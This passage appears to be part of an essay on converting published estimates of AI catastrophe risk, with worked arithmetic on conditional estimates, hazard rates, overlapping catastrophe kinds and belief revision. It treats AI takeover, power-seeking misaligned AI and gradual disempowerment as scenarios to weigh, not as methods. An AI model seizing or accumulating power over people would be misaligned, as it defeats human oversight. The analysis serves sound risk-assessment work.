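Good Judgment's superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it does, gave catastrophe a 6% chance by 2200. The product, 2.4%, covers only the futures in which AGI arrives by 2070, and the typical error is to report it as the whole risk. The same panel gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2100, which implies a 20% chance that it arrives between 2070 and 2100, with at least a century left before the 2200 deadline.

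The panel did not estimate the risk in the remaining futures, so a reader has to supply her own estimate. Suppose she thinks AGI is just as dangerous if it arrives a little later, and puts the chance of catastrophe by 2200 at 2% if AGI has not arrived by 2100.

| When AGI arrives | Probability | Risk by 2200 in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070 | 40% | 6% (panel) | 2.4 points |
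| 2070 to 2100 | 20% | 6% (assumed) | 1.2 points |
| After 2100 or never | 40% | 2% (assumed) | 0.8 points |
| Total | 100% | | 4.4% |

Almost half of the 4.4% comes from her own assumptions. If she has no view about the later branches, the panel's figures still imply a risk of at least 2.4%.

A different mistake is to treat two definitions as interchangeable. The panel put the probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 at 80%, twice its figure for AGI. Someone who treats the two terms as synonyms might multiply 80% by 6% and get 4.8%. But the 6% is conditional on AGI. If AGI always counts as an APS system, the 80% consists of 40% with AGI and 40% with APS systems only, and 4.8% is correct only if both groups of futures are equally dangerous. If the risk with APS systems only is 1%, the total is 2.8%. Carlsmith accepts that the definitions differ enough for 80% and 40% to be compatible,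 but leaves open whether they differ enough to justify so large a gap.

The 1/x limit on changes in credence also applies to conditions. If supposing A makes catastrophe x times as likely, the probability of A can't exceed 1/x. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction by 2100 when they supposed that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Anyone who does this coherently must give that arrival less than a 25% chance. A reader who combined the tournament's 0.38% and its fourfold increase with the other panel's 40% for AGI would contradict herself. Her estimate of extinction given AGI would be 1.52%, and 40% of that is 0.61%, which is already more than her overall estimate of 0.38%.

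A conditional estimate can also go out of date. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual analysis that offers no probabilities of its own, points out that a safeguard may mainly prevent disasters from which people would have recovered. Suppose AI causes a civilisation-scale disaster in 100 of 1,000 equally likely futures, and the damage is permanent in 20 of those 100. A new safeguard prevents 60 of the 80 recoverable disasters but only 5 of the 20 permanent ones. Of the 35 disasters left, 15 are permanent, so the chance that a disaster is permanent has risen from 20% to 43%, although the overall risk of permanent disaster has fallen from 2% to 1.5%. A reader who multiplied the new 3.5% chance of disaster by the old 20% would get 0.7%, less than half the correct 1.5%.

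### From one deadline to another

Moving a deadline requires an assumption about how the risk spreads over time. The usual tool is a hazard rate, which is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the rate is a constant h, the probability of catastrophe within t years is:

P(C within t years) = 1 − e^(−ht)

To convert an estimate from one period to another, nobody has to calculate h, because the formula rearranges to:

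new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk)^(new length / old length)

Carlsmith's 5% from 2021 covers the 49 years to 2070. Extending it to 2100 makes the period 79 years:

1 − 0.95^(79/49) = 0.079

If the hazard is constant, a 5% risk by 2070 therefore becomes about 8% by 2100, or roughly 0.1% a year. Multiplying 5% by 79/49 gives almost the same answer, but that shortcut fails for high risks. It would turn Soares's 77% into 124%, where the formula gives 91%.

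The more serious error is to assume a constant hazard when the danger depends on a technology that doesn't exist yet. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament didn't make this assumption. They gave the probability that, by each of three dates, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median forecasts imply approximately the hazard rates below.

| | Superforecasters, risk by end of period | Superforecasters, yearly hazard | Specialists, risk by end of period | Specialists, yearly hazard |
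|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.35% | 0.04% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.73% | 0.04% | 5% | 0.24% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 2.13% | 0.03% | 12% | 0.15% |

Both groups put the highest yearly hazard between 2030 and 2050. Extending the superforecasters' 2030 figure at a constant rate would give 0.1% by 2100, about a twentieth of their actual estimate. The same method would give 3.4% for the specialists, who estimated 12%.

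A reader who thinks the danger comes at the moment AI becomes powerful enough needs a different formula. If catastrophe either follows soon after that moment or doesn't happen at all, and the danger is the same whenever the moment comes, then:

new risk = old risk × P(AI arrives by new date) / P(AI arrives by old date)

Here are three readers who all give catastrophe a 5% chance by 2070 but expect AI to arrive at different times.

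| Arrival by 2070 | Arrival by 2100 | Risk once AI arrives | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| 40% | 60% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The middle row uses the superforecasters' dates for AGI and, by coincidence, comes close to the constant-hazard answer. The extra thirty years add almost nothing for the reader who expects AI early, since nearly all the danger will have passed by 2070, but they quadruple the risk for the reader who expects it late. Her estimate for 2070 is as low as 5% only because she thinks AI will probably not have arrived by then, though she considers it very dangerous once it does. If she also thinks a later arrival would give safety researchers time to make AI less dangerous, she should use a figure below 50% for arrivals after 2070.

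Harm may also come long after AGI arrives. Growiec and Prettner allow for this with their second route to doom, whereas earlier work by the economist Charles Jones treats the development of transformative AI as a one-off risk. Suppose, as an extreme case, that any catastrophe comes exactly 27 years after AGI arrives. On the superforecasters' dates, AGI has a 12% chance of arriving by 2043, in time to cause a catastrophe by 2070, and a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, in time to cause one by 2097. A 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 would then imply a risk of at least 17% by 2100.

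Over longer periods, the estimated risk can depend almost entirely on the assumption about hazard. At the constant rate implied by Carlsmith's 5%, the risk over 3,000 years is about 96%. If the danger instead comes only once, soon after APS systems become feasible, his estimate can't exceed 7.9%, which is its value if they are certain to become feasible. Anyone comparing his estimate with one for several thousand years therefore has to decide first whether the danger eventually passes.

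Sometimes both the date and the outcome of an estimate change without anyone noticing. Growiec and Prettner cite Toby Ord as giving a one-in-six probability of human extinction by 2100. Ord's figure, published in 2020, is for existential catastrophe over the following century, so it runs to 2120 and includes catastrophes that people survive. At a constant hazard, one in six by 2120 is about 13.6% by 2100. The change of date would make less difference if most of the danger comes with AI and AI comes early. In either case, converting Ord's figure to a probability of extinction also requires the share of his catastrophes that are extinctions.

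### From one kind of catastrophe to several

An estimate for several kinds of catastrophe has to allow for futures that belong to more than one kind. For two kinds, A and B:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The total probability of catastrophe is at least the probability of the most likely kind and at most the sum of the probabilities of all kinds, or 100% if the sum is higher. If the probability is 10% for misaligned AI and 5% for misuse, the total is between 10% and 15%. It is 10% if every catastrophic misuse also involves misaligned AI, and 15% if no future contains both.

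In his review of Carlsmith's report, Lifland gives the six premises credences that multiply to 30%, and he predicts "~35-40%" for any existential catastrophe brought about by AI. The extra 5 to 10 points are his probability that some other AI catastrophe happens and the six-premise one doesn't. His probability that another kind happens, whether or not the six-premise one does, could be much higher if the two often overlap. Besides misuse and accidents, the extra points cover some power-seeking scenarios that Lifland thought Carlsmith's premises missed.

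A reader who wants to widen Carlsmith's 5% in the same way can't simply borrow the 5 to 10 points. There are at least two ways to carry over Lifland's opinion:

- She can keep the ratio. Lifland's total is 1.17 to 1.33 times his six-premise figure, which turns Carlsmith's 5% into about 6% to 7%.
- She can keep the conditional credence. Lifland gives other catastrophes a 7% to 14% chance if the six-premise one doesn't happen (5 to 10 points out of the remaining 70). Applying that to Carlsmith's remaining 95% gives a total of about 12% to 19%.

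Keeping the ratio makes sense if the different kinds of catastrophe have the same causes, so that someone who is less worried about power-seeking should also be less worried about the rest, while keeping the conditional credence makes sense if they are largely unrelated. Ratios borrowed from people with very different views can be misleading. In the adversarial collaboration, widening the outcome from existential catastrophe to the broader set of harms by 2100 less than doubled the concerned group's median but multiplied the sceptics' by more than sixty.

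Common causes matter most in long lists. Suppose a reader names ten ways AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each of them 5%. If the ten are independent, the chance of at least one is 40%. But suppose she chose 5% because she sees a 10% chance of a reckless race between AI developers. She thinks each catastrophe would have an independent 50% chance in such a race and could not happen without one. The chance of at least one is then just under 10%. She gives each item 5% in both cases, so nobody could tell from the list alone whether her overall estimate should be 40% or 10%.

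Sienicki and Sienicki give reasons to expect such links. Competition between companies may weaken safeguards, failures within an organisation may give an AI access it shouldn't have, and people who misuse AI may use autonomous systems. They therefore don't treat the pathways as independent or mutually exclusive. One of Carlsmith's anonymous reviewers similarly complained that Carlsmith's framing neglects the correlation between catastrophes from misuse and from misalignment.

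Double counting usually comes from the way someone draws up the list. A list with entries for misaligned AI (10%), misuse (5%) and cyberattacks (4%) mixes causes with methods. If a misaligned AI destroys the power grid, that future belongs under both "misaligned AI" and "cyberattacks". When every catastrophic cyberattack has one of the two listed causes, the total can't exceed 15%, although the three entries sum to 19%. The safest remedy is to ask of each new entry how likely it is that this happens and nothing earlier on the list does. The answers can then be added without any correction:

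P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

Sienicki and Sienicki use a division of this kind to include outcomes that involve no disaster. They add the probability of permanent loss through a civilisation-scale catastrophe to the probability of permanent loss without one. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance of happening, and a 20% chance of leading to permanent loss if it does, would arrive at only 2% without the second term. If she also gives a 3% chance to humanity losing control for good without any acute catastrophe, her total is 5%.

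It can be hard to tell afterwards which scenarios a forecaster included. One of Good Judgment's superforecasters gave credences in Carlsmith's six premises that multiply to 0.4%, but an overall probability of 15%. If the forecaster meant the 15% to cover every AI catastrophe, almost all of it comes from scenarios in which at least one premise is false. If the forecaster meant only catastrophes in which all six premises are true, the two answers contradict each other.

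### From a known list to a longer one

Every conversion so far has used scenarios the reader already had in mind, but sometimes she notices a new one. An example is gradual disempowerment, in which people and institutions hand one decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer take control back. No AI has to seize power, and people may remain alive and prosperous throughout. A reader who had pictured only sudden takeovers and deliberate misuse now has to give this scenario a credence, even though her existing credences already add up to 100%.

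Suppose she had given 10% to an AI takeover, 5% to catastrophic misuse, 5% to "some other AI catastrophe" and 80% to none of these. After reading about gradual disempowerment, she wants to give it 4%. The 4% could come from three places.

| | Before | From "some other" | From "no catastrophe" | From all in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 10% | 10% | 10% | 9.6% |
| Misuse | 5% | 5% | 5% | 4.8% |
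| Gradual disempowerment | – | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Some other AI catastrophe | 5% | 1% | 5% | 4.8% |
| No catastrophe | 80% | 80% | 76% | 76.8% |
| Total risk | 20% | 20% | 24% | 23.2% |

"Some other AI catastrophe" is a catch-all hypothesis, which covers whatever the named possibilities leave out. Like Carlsmith's extra point or two, it reserves some probability for scenarios that nobody can describe yet. If that reserve was adequate, a new scenario should change the total very little, because the reader had already allowed for it. Steele and Stefánsson write in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that many philosophers who have worked on this problem use a catch-all or something like it. Those philosophers were mostly thinking of scientific theories. A physicist in 1890 could not have given a credence to special relativity, but she could have given one to "some theory nobody has thought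 of yet".

Taking the probability from every entry in proportion is the rule that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø call reverse Bayesianism. In their original paper, Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive rules of this kind from assumptions about how people choose between options as they become aware of more of them. The core of the rule is that the ratio between any two old credences stays the same:

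new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B)

If the new scenario gets a credence of n, this means multiplying every old credence by 1 − n. In the example, each old entry keeps 96% of its value, so takeover remains twice as probable as misuse. The rule is attractive because it reverses ordinary learning. When someone rules out a possibility, Bayes' rule sets its credence to zero and scales up the others without changing their ratios. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine n, so the reader has to arrive at her 4% by judging the new scenario herself.

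The philosopher Anna Mahtani argues that no rule based only on the old credences can be right in every case. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes two situations that begin with identical numbers. In one of them, you are staying at a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and you hear singing in the shower. You give 50% to the landlord and 50% to Bob. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the other situation, you are about to see a coin tossed and give 50% to heads and 50% to tails, which you take to mean a picture of a lion. Then you realise that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. If the new possibility gets 20% in each case, the sensible results are different:

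| Shower | Before | After | Coin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 50% | 40% | Heads | 50% | 50% |
| Bob | 50% | 40% | Lion | 50% | 30% |
| Another tenant | – | 20% | Stonehenge | – | 20% |

In the shower case, the landlord and Bob should stay equally likely, as reverse Bayesianism requires, and the chance that the singer is a tenant rises from 50% to 60%. In the coin case, the chance of tails should stay at 50%, so the probability given to the new possibility has to come entirely from the lion. The old numbers and the logical relations between the possibilities are the same in both cases, so the different answers come from what you know about flats and coins.

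The reader's 20% for an AI catastrophe could resemble either case. If she reached it by adding up separate dangers, gradual disempowerment is like another tenant. It is a further way for things to go wrong, so her total should rise. But she may have started from a general belief that a species which builds something more capable than itself has a 20% chance of losing its future, and then divided that 20% among the scenarios she could name. Then gradual disempowerment is like Stonehenge, and her total should stay at 20%. The 4 points for gradual disempowerment should come out of the other scenarios, leaving 8% for takeover, 4% for misuse and 4% for the catch-all.

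Taking the probability from "no catastrophe" makes most sense if she had been counting such futures there. When she imagined the next century going well, she may have pictured people living comfortably in a world run by AI systems, without asking whether people could still change course. In that case, she has split an old possibility into two finer ones. Philosophers call this refinement, as opposed to expansion, which adds a possibility incompatible with all the old ones. Her credence that people will be alive and comfortable doesn't have to change, but her estimate of catastrophe rises by 4 points because she now classes some of those futures as a permanent loss. That classification is partly a judgement about values, like Carlsmith's sixth premise.

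Some philosophers would treat every new scenario as a refinement. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, De Canson rejects the common argument that orthodox Bayesianism can't handle new possibilities because catch-alls are defective. On her account, becoming aware of something means getting better at distinguishing possibilities that one had previously grouped together. Readers who accept this don't need a special rule for gradual disempowerment, but they do need to work out which of their old entries contained it.

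Steele and Stefánsson also object to keeping the old ratios fixed, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In their example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This possibility should make an affair seem less likely compared with an ordinary friendship, which changes the ratio between two old possibilities. Similarly, a reader who realises that people may hand over control voluntarily might conclude that AI systems will seldom need to seize it. She should then lower her credence in a takeover proportionally more than her credence in misuse, even though reverse Bayesianism would keep them at two to one.

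She can decide how much credence to give the new scenario by asking how surprised she would have been to learn that it was true. Mahtani argues that people often have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. Hearing that a third person lived in Bob's flat would hardly surprise you on your first visit, but it would astonish you if you had stayed there often and knew both men well. You would not have thought of the possibility before in either case. Surprise is only a rough guide for AI scenarios, because a vivid account of gradual disempowerment can make people feel they had half expected it all along.

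The catch-all may also need revision. If the reader takes the 4% from "some other AI catastrophe", she leaves only 1% for everything she still hasn't thought of. But having missed a scenario worth 4% is a reason to expect more omissions, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that people give catch-all entries too little probability. If she restores the catch-all to 5% by taking the difference from "no catastrophe", her total rises to 24%, the same as if she had taken the 4% from "no catastrophe" at the start.
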